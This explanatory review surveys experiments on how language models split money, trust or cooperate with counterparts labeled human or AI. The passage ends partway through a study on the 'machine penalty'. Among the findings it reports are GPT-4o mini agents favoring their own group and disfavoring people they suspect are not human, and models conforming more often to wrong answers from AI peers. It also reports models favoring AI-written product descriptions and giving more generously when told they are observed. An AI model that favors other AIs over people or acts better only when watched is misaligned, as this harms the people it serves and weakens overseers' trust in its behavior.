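# How language models treat counterparts labeled human or AI in economic games

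## The four games and how a language model is made to play them

Economic games are short exercises in which players divide or invest a sum of money under fixed rules. Economists have long used them to study generosity, fairness and trust in people. Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games, and some vary whether the prompt identifies the other player as a human or another AI. The other player is the counterpart, and the words that identify it as human or AI are the label.

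In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used one prompt that gave the model $10 to split with "a person", who could accept the split or refuse it and leave both sides with nothing. A second prompt replaced the person with "another artificial intelligence model". According to their regression, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, offered the person about 16.7% of the money and the AI about 8.8%. Gemma 3, a Google model, offered the person 11% and the AI 50%. Researchers disagree about whether gaps like these reflect a preference for one kind of counterpart, and the answer depends a good deal on the game.

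### Rules, predictions and what people do

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. A dictator who gives x out of $10 ends with 10 − x, and the recipient ends with x. A dictator who cares only about their own money keeps all of it. But *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum.

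Cochard and Flage also set out a standard way to model such choices, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For a dictator who still has more than the recipient, the formula amounts to putting a weight β on the recipient's money and 1 − β on the dictator's own. Giving away a dollar then loses 1 − β and gains β, so the dictator gives only if β is above 1/2, and then gives until the two have equal amounts. Here, "regard" means a weight of this kind, which is how much the counterpart's payoff counts for its own sake in a player's choices, apart from any guess about what the counterpart will do. The formula is crude, since it predicts gifts of nothing or of half and very little in between. But it shows that equal gifts do not prove equal regard, because a player could weight a human's money at 0.4 and an AI's at 0.1 and still give nothing to either.

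The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. This outcome is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one available at every stage, given what will follow. Human proposers instead share slightly more than 40% on average, and an even split is the most common offer, according to the meta-analyses that Araujo and Uhlig cite. Human responders reject about 16% of positive offers.

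Researchers can also ask a responder directly for the smallest share it would accept, called its minimum acceptable offer. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this minimum is α/(1 + 2α) of the total, where α is a second number that measures how much the responder minds getting less than the proposer. A responder with an α of 0 accepts any offer, and one with an α of 1 accepts nothing below a third. The minimum stays below one half however large α grows.

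In the ultimatum game the responder can veto the proposal, so a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that people typically offer more in this game than in the dictator game, which has no veto. This suggests that people make part of their offer to avoid rejection. Of the ten language models tested on both games, only five showed the same pattern. The other five gave away more as dictators than they offered as proposers, so this explanation does not fit them, at least not in the form that works for people.

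In the trust game, a sender starts with an amount E and passes x of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the transfer on the way, and the receiver then returns a share r of the tripled sum. The sender ends with

E − x + 3rx

and so gains from sending only if r is above 1/3. Suppose the sender passes on $6 out of $10. The receiver now holds $18. If half of that comes back, the sender finishes with $13; if a sixth comes back, with $7. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing.

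Here too, people send and return far more than predicted. In *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), 7,236 adults in six countries played for real money. Senders passed on an average of 60% of their endowment, and receivers returned 34% of what they had available, compared with 50% and 37% in an earlier meta-analysis. The 34% is not directly comparable with the break-even third, because the receivers' available funds included an endowment of their own. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, collected 84 replications of the game and found that average transfers ranged from 31% to 76% of the endowment. Differences in experimental procedure accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in sending. Since averages vary this much between groups of people, a language model should not be expected to give one stable number in this game.

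A sender may also have two motives, expecting a return and wanting the receiver to get three dollars for every one given up. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, describe an experiment that separated these with a dictator version, in which the transfer still tripled but the receiver could send nothing back. Average transfers fell from $5.97 to $3.63, so people still sent about three fifths as much when they could get no return. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, ran the same two games on GPT-4, and transfers fell much less, from $6.9 to $6.3. Kovacs and colleagues found a compatible result for people, in that giving in a dictator game correlated with sending more strongly than anything else they measured, including expected returns.

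The last of the four is the public goods game, where players choose at the same time how much to put into a common pot. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a two-player version. Each player receives 10 points per round and contributes C of them. The total contribution T grows by a factor of 1.6 and the two split the result equally, so that each earns

(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

for the round. A contributed point brings 0.8 back to its giver and 0.8 to the other player. If both put in everything, both earn 16; if neither puts in anything, both keep 10. But the giver always loses 0.2 on each point, whatever the other player does, and the prediction for selfish players is therefore zero. If one player puts in 8 and the other 2, the first earns 10 and the second 16. Group size matters to these sums. With the same multiplier and four players, a point would return only 0.4 to its giver.

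Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled data from 237 public goods games played by people. First-round contributions averaged 49% of the endowment and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Burton-Chellew and West think confusion explains this pattern better than altruism does. Many players, they argue, do not understand at first that contributing costs them money, and they learn it by playing. They cite studies in which people contributed similar amounts when they knew they were playing with computers, which gain nothing from the money. Many economists instead interpret the early contributions as altruism that declines when others fail to match it. If Burton-Chellew and West are right, even the human benchmark for this game is weak evidence of regard for others.

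A player still gives up only 0.2 to give the counterpart 0.8. With a weight of β on the counterpart's payoff and 1 − β on the player's own, contributing is worthwhile once β passes 0.2, whereas giving in an ordinary dictator game requires β to pass 1/2. The public goods game could therefore in principle detect a mild regard for the counterpart that the dictator game would miss. But the game usually runs for many rounds (20 in Long and Teplica's case), so a contribution in round three may be an attempt to get a larger one from the counterpart in round four.

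### How a model "plays"

A language model plays a game by continuing a text. The researcher writes out the rules, asks for a decision, and records the number the model returns. Most setups split the text into a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the task. In one of the dictator prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt reads "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The user message then asks the model to divide $100 and output only a whole number. In this version, each dollar the model gives up delivers only 25 cents to the other player, so β would have to exceed 0.8 for a gift to be worth it. Other versions describe the decision maker as generous or egoistic.

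*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) treats results from a single prompt as a weak guide to how a model behaves, so it proposes a framework that varies the system prompt and adds neutral rewordings of the task.

Researchers give a model the same prompt many times because models usually produce text with some randomness. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. A setting called temperature controls how closely it sticks to the most likely pieces, and a higher temperature makes it choose less likely ones more often. Xie and colleagues and Long and Teplica set the temperature to 1, while Polachek and colleagues kept each model's default and asked each model 150 times per condition. Araujo and Uhlig started with 100 repetitions but settled on 50 because the answers hardly varied. They began each repetition with a blank context so that no answer could influence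 the next.

Collecting 150 answers from a model is closer to asking one human participant the same question 150 times than to asking 150 participants once each. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of how this model responds to this exact wording, but they don't show how it would respond to a paraphrase. A tiny margin of error around an average can hide this limitation.

Researchers also have to get a usable number from each reply. Araujo and Uhlig required a fixed template with a short rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to give, and discarded any reply in which the two amounts didn't add up to the total. Polachek and colleagues asked for only the number and excluded replies that strayed too far from the instruction. These exclusions can shrink the sample considerably. At the highest stake, Polachek and colleagues planned for 300 replies per game from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their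 reported comparison uses 297 for the dictator game and 226 for the ultimatum game. If a model breaks the format more often under one label than under the other, the two averages no longer describe comparable sets of answers.

Researchers also choose whether to ask the model for a rationale before it decides, which may affect the decision. Long and Teplica asked their models to explain themselves before each contribution in their first study but not in their second, partly to see whether the request made a difference.

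Some studies give the model a persona to play. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 of them, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, to mimic the variety of a human subject pool. This brings the setup closer to the human experiments, but a model that plays a human office worker and sends less money to an AI may be showing how it thinks office workers behave rather than how it would behave itself. Araujo and Uhlig avoided personas because they wanted the model's baseline response, but they did vary its role. In the own-behalf role the model plays for itself, and in the advising role a human user asks it what to offer.

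Finally, there is usually no money. Participants in the study by Kovacs and colleagues knew that one of their games, picked at random, would pay out in cash, but a model told that it has $10 only receives text saying so. Often the counterpart described in the prompt doesn't exist or isn't the one the model is playing against. Long and Teplica, for example, told models that they were playing against themselves when they were playing against a different company's model. In most of these experiments, the description in the prompt is the only information the model has about its counterpart.

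### From a difference in giving to a disposition

The label effect is the average amount a model gives to a counterpart labeled human minus the average it gives to one labeled AI. For example, a model might answer a $10 dictator game four times under each label. If it gives the human $5, $5, $4 and $6, and the AI $4, $3, $5 and $4, the averages are $5 and $4. The label effect is then +$1, or +10 percentage points of the endowment. A positive effect means the model gives more to the human. In the case at the start, GPT-5 mini has a label effect of about +8 points and Gemma has one of −39. Minimum acceptable offers are read differently because a responder is setting the least it will accept, so a higher minimum toward humans means the model is harder on them.

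The definition assumes that only the label changes, which is hard to arrange. For example, the word "another" in "another artificial intelligence model" also implies that the model playing the game is an AI, while the prompt about "a person" doesn't imply this.

The dictator game comes closest of the four to isolating regard for the counterpart. The recipient cannot reject, repay or retaliate, so the dictator's payoff does not depend on predicting its behavior. In the other three games, the label can affect a player's choices even if the player has no regard for the counterpart. For example, a selfish sender in the trust game who expected humans to return half of the tripled sum and AIs a fifth would send everything to a human and nothing to an AI. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, draw the same distinction in personality research. They argue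 that unconditional concern for others should affect behavior in games where a player can exploit someone, while beliefs about how decent other people are should affect behavior in games where a player depends on someone's unknown choice. Their data from more than 2,000 people supported the claim about beliefs, but unconditional concern predicted behavior in only one of the two games where it should have. The dictator game is still an imperfect measure of regard. A model might split the money evenly because its training text contains many even splits, without giving any weight to the recipient's payoff.

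A disposition here means a stable tendency to treat a kind of counterpart in a certain way across wordings, games and settings. This is close to the standard psychologists apply to human traits, which Popov and Thielmann, following an earlier author, define as "relatively enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, and behaviors". To count as a disposition, a label effect should keep its sign when someone paraphrases the prompt, when the stakes go from $10 to $10,000, and when the model moves from the dictator game to one of the others (after allowing for what it expects the counterpart to do). The effect should also appear outside games, in tasks that aren't explicitly about generosity.

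Making the same choices under different wordings is a demanding test, and people do not always pass it. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that players in one experiment trusted more when the instructions called the others "partners" instead of "opponents", and that players in another earned more in a "Trust Game" than in the identical "Power Game". They doubt that the trust game measures a stable trait even in humans. A language model whose choices change with the wording is not unusual in that respect, but the change is still a reason not to infer a disposition from any single result.

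There are four main views of what the label effects mean. The first is that models favor other AIs, perhaps out of in-group favoritism, which means giving more to members of one's own group because they belong to it. The second is that models favor humans and give more weight to a person's payoff than to a machine's. The third is that models respond to how they expect each kind of counterpart to behave, so they may give different amounts even if they value both equally. The fourth is that the difference comes from the prompt, and rewording it without changing the game could shrink or reverse the effect.

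## The view that models favor other AIs

People tend to favor their own groups, and the text that language models learn from contains a lot of this favoritism. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favored the in-group and disparaged outsiders. So did some of the models further trained to follow instructions.

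A model that has picked up this habit and also takes itself to be an AI might treat other AIs as "we". It would then give more to an AI than to a human even in a dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return, and its label effect would be negative. Gemma 3's much larger offer to an AI in the ultimatum game is consistent with this view, but it may instead reflect a prediction of what each counterpart would accept. The main dictator-game evidence for the view is older and comes from a single model.

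### A dictator game played for tokens

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran the experiment in December 2022 and published it the next month as *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent*. They tested four OpenAI models and paid them in tokens, the units of text OpenAI bills by. Tokens can buy more output from a model, so the payoffs had some value outside the prompt, unlike the imaginary $10 in most later studies.

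Before any sharing, each model had to pick its own payoff from a range, with nobody else affected. A gift is a sacrifice only if the giver would otherwise have kept the money, so a 30% gift from a model that picks numbers more or less at random is not evidence of generosity. The most capable of the four models, text-davinci-003, took the largest available payoff in 92% of trials, while each of the other three did so less than half the time.

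The models then played dictator games with five recipients: three AIs, the human experimenter and an anonymous charity. Text-davinci-003's median gift was between 32% and 36% of the endowment when the recipient was an AI, 24% when it was the charity and 22% when it was the experimenter. The label effect is about −10 to −14 percentage points, measured between medians, not averages. The gifts to AIs were a little above the 28.3% that human dictators give on average. The three weaker models showed no pattern across recipients, as one would expect, since they did not reliably choose more tokens for themselves either.

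Johnson and Obradovich compare the result with two kinds of selective generosity in living things. One is parochialism, in which people are generous within their group and less so outside it. The other is kin altruism, in which animals help relatives at a cost to themselves. Both comparisons fit the order of the gifts, but kin altruism doesn't explain their size. Biologists usually account for it with Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative pays off in evolutionary terms when

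rB > C

Here C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1 for identical twins). A dictator who gives up one token delivers one token, so B equals C, and the rule favors giving only if r is above 1, which is impossible. The rule could favor a gift if the recipient had more use for the token than the giver, but nothing in the experiment suggests that. A language model also has no evolutionary history of helping relatives. If text-davinci-003 did favor its own kind, it more likely learned this from human writing, so parochialism is the better comparison.

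The design leaves room for other explanations, however. Johnson and Obradovich identified the AI recipients only by their product names. A name like "text-davinci-003" is not explicitly labeled as an AI's, and a model whose training data predated the product might not have recognized it. The in-group explanation holds only if the model classified both itself and the recipient as AIs, and the sizes of the gifts can't show whether it did either.

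A more serious problem is that the payoff changed along with the recipient. Tokens given to an AI remained in use for AI, while tokens given to the experimenter or the charity became money. Median gifts to the experimenter and the charity were only two points apart, though the two have little in common except that neither is an AI and both received money. The gap in giving therefore coincides with the change in the form of payment. A model might have given AIs more because tokens seemed more useful to AIs than to the other recipients, without favoring AIs. Another condition, in which the experimenter received tokens to spend on a model, would have helped separate the two explanations.

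The experimenter is also an unusual stand-in for people in general. The experimenter set up the game and supplied the endowment, so giving some of it back is different from sharing it with a stranger. The charity condition partly addresses this problem, because the charity did neither, but a charity is an organization rather than a person.

No one can now add the missing conditions, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024. The result remains the clearest case of a model giving more to AIs in a dictator game with something at stake. But it is one result from one model that is several generations out of date.

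### When the other group is human

If models treat AIs as their in-group, they should favor their own side most when the other side is human. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, in which people favored members of their own group even though the groups were arbitrary.

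Wang and colleagues created 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a two-row table. One recipient got the number in the top row and the other got the number in the bottom row. The agent received nothing in that trial, whatever it chose. When the recipients came from different groups, the one from the agent's own group got the top number, and lower-numbered columns favored that recipient. Column 7 always gave both the same amount.

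The researchers used three kinds of table, which differed in how much the other group lost when the agent's own group gained. In the double-penalty table, one side typically lost 4 when the other gained 2. In the equal-penalty table, one side lost 1 when the other gained 1, and in the half-penalty table, one side lost 2 when the other gained 4.

In one condition, the researchers split the agents into two equal groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. The last two columns of the table below show the average choice when one recipient came from each group.

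| Table | Column 1 (own group / other group) | Column 7 (own group / other group) | Average choice, both groups agents | Average choice, other group labeled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 / −21 | 0 / 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 / 6 | 12 / 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 19 / −14 | −2 / −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages stayed between about 6.5 and 7.1, close to an even split. So the agents clearly favored their own group over other agents, even in the double-penalty table, where favoritism reduced the total number of points. In the half-penalty table favoritism increased the total, but a wish to create more points is not enough to explain their choices. When both recipients came from one group, the agents stayed near the middle of that table, although either end would have produced nine more points overall.

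When Wang and colleagues swapped the two rows of the equal-penalty table, the agents' choices moved to the other side, so a habit of picking columns on the left does not explain the favoritism. The favoritism also grew over repeated trials. Each agent wrote notes after a trial and carried them into the next, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these notes reinforced the distinction between the groups.

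When the other group was human, the favoritism disappeared in all three tables. In the equal-penalty table, the average choice gave roughly 12.3 points to the agent's fellow group member and 11.7 to the human, a difference that Wang and colleagues could not distinguish from the even treatment within groups. When the outsider was another agent, the split was about 14.8 to 9.2. Outsiders labeled human therefore received about 2.5 points more than agent outsiders, which is a positive label effect. The in-group account predicts the reverse, because a human outsider differs from the agent both in group and in being human, while an AI outsider differs only in group.

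The experiment therefore supports only part of the view. It shows that a model can pick up in-group favoritism from an arbitrary group name, which the in-group account requires, but it doesn't show that models treat other AIs as their in-group. The prompts gave each agent the persona of a middle-school boarding student with a name, interests and a group letter, A or B. One agent chose column 1, which gave 19 points to one recipient and took 14 from the other, and said it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A". A model can give this reason without classifying anyone as an AI.

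The prompt also told the agents that their final outcomes would depend on the points others gave them. An agent that expected group members to favor one another could have favored its own group in return. Allocations were anonymous, so it couldn't earn a favor from any particular recipient, but it might still have followed what it took to be the group's custom.

The favoritism returned when agents became unsure whether the other group was human. In the condition where this doubt had the least effect, the average choice moved to between 6.2 and 6.5. In the condition where it had the most effect, the average in the half-penalty table was 2.2, lower than when both groups were agents. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn a norm of fairness toward humans, which holds back a more basic group bias only while the model believes that a human is present. They reasonably regard this as a risk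 to people, since a person whom an agent mistakes for a program could lose out.

But it is weak evidence that models prefer AIs to humans. An agent that doubts the "human" label thinks the recipient may be another simulated student, and treats it much like an agent from the other group. The agents never clearly disfavored recipients they firmly believed were human.

All 64 agents were also copies of one small model, and they lost nothing by favoring classmates. Their choices can't show whether they would have given up their own points to do so.

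### Going along with other AIs

The newest support for the in-group account comes from an experiment on conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer. Each model also saw the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers measured how often the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the wrong one.

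With no group labels, the model conformed to the wrong answers in 13.3% of trials. In the AI–human version, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" while others were human. This avoids two weaknesses of the earlier experiments, in which the model had to recognize a product name or play a schoolchild. Conformity rose to 17.4% when the seven wrong answers came from AI assistants. It was 11.8% when they came from humans, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

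The 5.6-point gap between the two labels is modest. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the models to a meaningless Group Blue, the models conformed to a Blue majority in 16.4% of trials and to a Green majority in 4.2%, a gap more than twice as large. It would be strange for an invented team's color to matter more than the AI label if AIs were a natural in-group for these models. Soffer and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the models discounted the Green group but not humans. Training may have taught the models to defer to people, or they may have assumed that unlabeled participants were human, so the human label added no information.

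When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabeled majority fell to 6.7%. The AI and human labels no longer made a significant difference, and only the color groups still had a small effect. A disposition to side with AIs should not disappear because the model thinks for longer. However, Soffer and colleagues point out that operators may keep using models without reasoning because they are cheaper.

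Conformity also differs from generosity, because a model that adopts another participant's answer gives that participant nothing. The model may conform because it expects AI assistants to be better at the science and logic questions that made up most of the test. This can't be the whole explanation, since belonging to Group Blue implies no skill, but the AI–human comparison alone cannot distinguish trust in AIs' accuracy from loyalty to them.

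### Preferring text that an AI wrote

Models also often prefer text written by AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found this in *AI–AI bias*, using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, they took a description written by a person and had a language model write another. For the products, the model worked from a bare list of features so that both texts would describe the same thing. In separate prompts, they then asked a model to recommend one of the two products, papers or films. Some models tend to choose whatever comes first, so they presented every pair in both orders.

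To check whether models preferred the AI's version only because it was better written, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written what. The gap between models and assistants was largest for products. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, models chose the AI-written version 89% of the time and the assistants 36%, compared with 78% and 61% for papers and 70% and 58% for films. When the older GPT-3.5 was the writer, the gaps were mostly smaller, and for films there was practically none (56% and 57%). Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary because only six people judged each set, but a 53-point gap for products is hard to attribute to the choice of assistants.

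Laurito and colleagues interpret the results as a possible form of discrimination against humans, and the preference could affect a person selling something through an AI shopping assistant in much the same way as discrimination would. But preferring AI-written text is different from giving to AIs in a game, since the prompts never identified who wrote each text. A model could prefer smooth, orderly prose because it produces such prose itself, without identifying it as AI-written. Laurito and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the models were reacting to signs of class, nationality or other social identity that were present in the human texts but not in the AI texts.

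Unlike the recipient in a dictator game, the description's author also gains nothing in the prompt. The model's task is to find the better product and recommend it to a user. Even a model that gave no weight to any AI's payoff could choose the AI-written description every time.

Some of the preference may be for a model's own text rather than for AI text in general. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied whether models favor content that resembles their own output. According to a summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), they found that hiring models tend to prefer resumes generated by the same model. A model with this tendency could rank a rival model's resume no higher than a human's. Long and Teplica told models that they were playing against themselves, so their games also test how a model treats itself rather than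 how it treats AIs in general. But Laurito and colleagues found preferences for text by other models, so self-preference doesn't explain all of their results.

Adding author labels to an experiment can separate liking a style from favoring an author. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. The researchers had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage, then asked 13 models which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, showing almost no preference. With correct labels, that share fell to 29.8%. When the labels were switched, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, the share rose to 64.1%.

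The labels alone moved the models' choices by 34.3 points in favor of the supposed human, compared with 13.7 points for 556 human participants. The models showed a similar bias when the labels read simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the AI was described as "award-winning", so Queneau's fame alone does not explain the result. In a second study, 14 models judged their own and one another's writing, and the bias was 25.8 points.

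A model that favored AIs would do the opposite once it could identify them. But this doesn't prove that a model cares about humans, since it may have learned from human critics that people write better than machines, and could apply that belief without caring what happens to either writer.

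## The view that models favor humans

A model that favors humans would have a positive label effect. The evidence for this view comes mainly from trust and bargaining games, which isolate favoritism less cleanly than a dictator game does. But the experiments, two of which date from 2026, cover many more models than the best dictator-game result for the opposite view, which comes from a single model.

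### An early result from the trust game

Xie and colleagues compared the two labels in their $10 trust game, using GPT-4, several older OpenAI models, and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Each model played the sender as each of the study's 53 personas. Most of the models sent more to a receiver described in the prompt as a human than to one described as an LLM.

Vicuna-33b, the example they single out, sent $4.6 to humans and $3.4 to LLMs, a label effect of about +12 percentage points. Compared with the same game without a label, the human label raised the transfer by $0.40 and the AI label lowered it by $0.84. So about two thirds of the gap came from sending less to AIs, and the model treated an unlabeled player more like a human than like an AI.

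The sender was also playing a human. Its persona prompt described it as a human being and included the instruction to "completely forget that you are an ai model", so the result may reflect the character rather than the model. The result also doesn't count against the in-group account, since a model that favors its own group would send more to humans after being told it was human.

The two prompts also differed in more than the label. For the human version, Xie and colleagues added one sentence to the persona description, "The other player is a real person." For the AI version, they rewrote the description of the game to pair the sender with "a complicated LLM" and call the receiver "it". A sender might send less to a partner described as complicated, whether human or AI.

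Xie and colleagues had the models write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount to send. In one example, GPT-4 played the same persona with a counterpart labeled human and with one labeled an LLM. It sent the human all $10, citing the "goodness and fair play in people" and saying it expected to get at least the original amount back. It sent the LLM $5 and kept the rest as protection against "possible exploitation". These explanations may not reflect what drove the choices. If they do, the persona trusted the human more, which is different from caring more about the human's payoff.

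Other social labels also affected transfers. GPT-4's personas sent $7.5 to women and $6.7 to men. The human–AI gap may therefore be just one of several social patterns that a model reproduces when it writes a character.

### Higher offers to humans in bargaining

The broadest evidence comes from *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), which replicates and extends Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. The proposer and the responder could each be a human or an AI, which gives four pairings. Stakes ran from $10 to $10,000. Gu collected 6,832 proposer and 8,532 responder decisions.

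All five models offered more to human responders than to AI responders, with gaps ranging from 4 to 25 percentage points. Average offers were between 30% and 47% of the money, close to what people offer. Araujo and Uhlig had seen some models keep nearly everything or give away much more than half, but Gu found no such extreme behavior.

The models also offered humans more when the proposer was an AI playing for itself rather than for a human user. Chat models are mostly used to help people, so a prompt that mentions a human client might lead them to favor humans. Gu's result makes that an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

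Gu also found that, as responders, the models set a minimum acceptable offer 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human than when they didn't. This is easier to understand as a copy of how people play than as a second sign of favor, because in a single round a higher minimum can only lose the human client money. If the proposer offers $25 out of $100, a responder with a minimum of 20% accepts and gets $25, while one with a minimum of 35% refuses and gets nothing.

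Proposers may also offer humans more to avoid rejection, not because they favor them. If human responders require 11 to 26 points more than AI responders, a proposer who wants only to avoid rejection should offer them more, and might add about the 4 to 25 points that Gu measured.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which human and AI players made proposals to opponents labeled human or AI, so models can be compared directly with people. The figures below are average opening offers, in points, from proposers who faced one opponent of each kind.

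| Proposer | Offer to opponent labeled human | Offer to opponent labeled AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.333 | 2.386 | +0.947 |
| AI | 3.233 | 2.583 | +0.650 |

The AI players favored opponents labeled human, but by only about two thirds as much as the human players did. Across human and AI proposers together, the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. It was larger when a proposer's two opponents had different labels (about 0.80 points) than when comparing proposers who faced only human-labeled opponents with those who faced only AI-labeled ones (0.49 points). Perhaps seeing both labels prompts proposers to rank their opponents. If so, experiments that show a model one label at a time could understate the effect when both are present.

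### Training to be good to people

One explanation for a positive label effect is that AI companies' training produces it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer, which tends to be helpful and polite, more likely. Since the model is helping a person in these answers, it might learn a general habit of treating people well that an AI counterpart doesn't trigger.

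The narrow version of this explanation is that the model is loyal to its user. That would not explain Gu's results, because the gap persisted when there was no user. The broad version is that the model is considerate toward any human, including one it is bargaining against. Wang, Gu and colleagues proposed much the same idea, a norm of fairness toward humans, to explain why their agents stopped favoring their own group.

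The broad form of this view predicts that the label effect should be weak or absent in a base model and appear with later training. It also predicts an effect in the dictator game, where consideration is the only reason to give. It does not explain well why models would be considerate only to people. Most polite habits, such as splitting things evenly, would apply just as easily to an AI, so a model that had simply learned to be nice would have a label effect near zero.

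Some indirect evidence suggests that models respond to the prospect of being judged. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which language models became more generous in the dictator and ultimatum games when the prompt said that a third party would observe their choices. This could result from training on human approval or from training on ordinary human text, which has many examples of people behaving better when someone is watching.

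### Imitation of how people treat machines

Models might also favor humans without being specially trained to do so. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that some models play the ultimatum game as people do because human text dominates their training data. If people also treat machines worse than they treat one another, a model could pick up that difference from the same text.

People mostly favor humans over AI in economic games. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, and the other player made separate choices for facing the person and for facing ChatGPT.

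| Decision | Toward a human | Toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: minimum acceptable offer out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: share of players who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
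| Coordination game: share who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns the most as long as the other player cooperates too. In the coordination game, both players named one of five planets and earned more if they matched. Players had no way to be generous in that game, but people still played it differently with ChatGPT, presumably because they found its choice harder to guess.

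All the differences disadvantage ChatGPT, but most are modest. One reason may be that a real person received whatever ChatGPT earned, so a lower offer to ChatGPT took money from a human. Participants' reactions were also partly mistaken. They rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, but ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma. It was, however, much less generous about returning money in the trust game. When participants did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as they did toward a person, much as Vicuna-33b did with its unlabeled receiver.

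How people treat a machine in economic games depends heavily on what happens to its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) asked people to choose repeatedly between a split that favored themselves and one that was better for the counterpart. They used both a dictator game and a game in which the counterpart moved first, and varied only who the counterpart was and where its money went.

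| Counterpart | Sharing rate |
|---|---|
| A human | 29.9% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9.4% |

People who weren't told who would receive the machine's money shared about as often as people who knew that the machine would keep it. This matters for language models because a prompt that says only "another artificial intelligence model" also doesn't say who gets the money. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed 160 experiments on people's cooperation with machines and found that 132 omitted this information. A model that imitated people faithfully would share with an AI about half as often as with a human if the prompt didn't say who would receive the AI's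 money, and considerably more often if the prompt named a person who would receive it.

Part of the difference in how people treat machines comes from a lack of concern for them rather than a fear of being cheated. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the "machine penalty", the usual name for people's lower cooperation with machines. They had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers gave each AI agent a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair persona meant weighing the agent's own interest slightly above the common interest.

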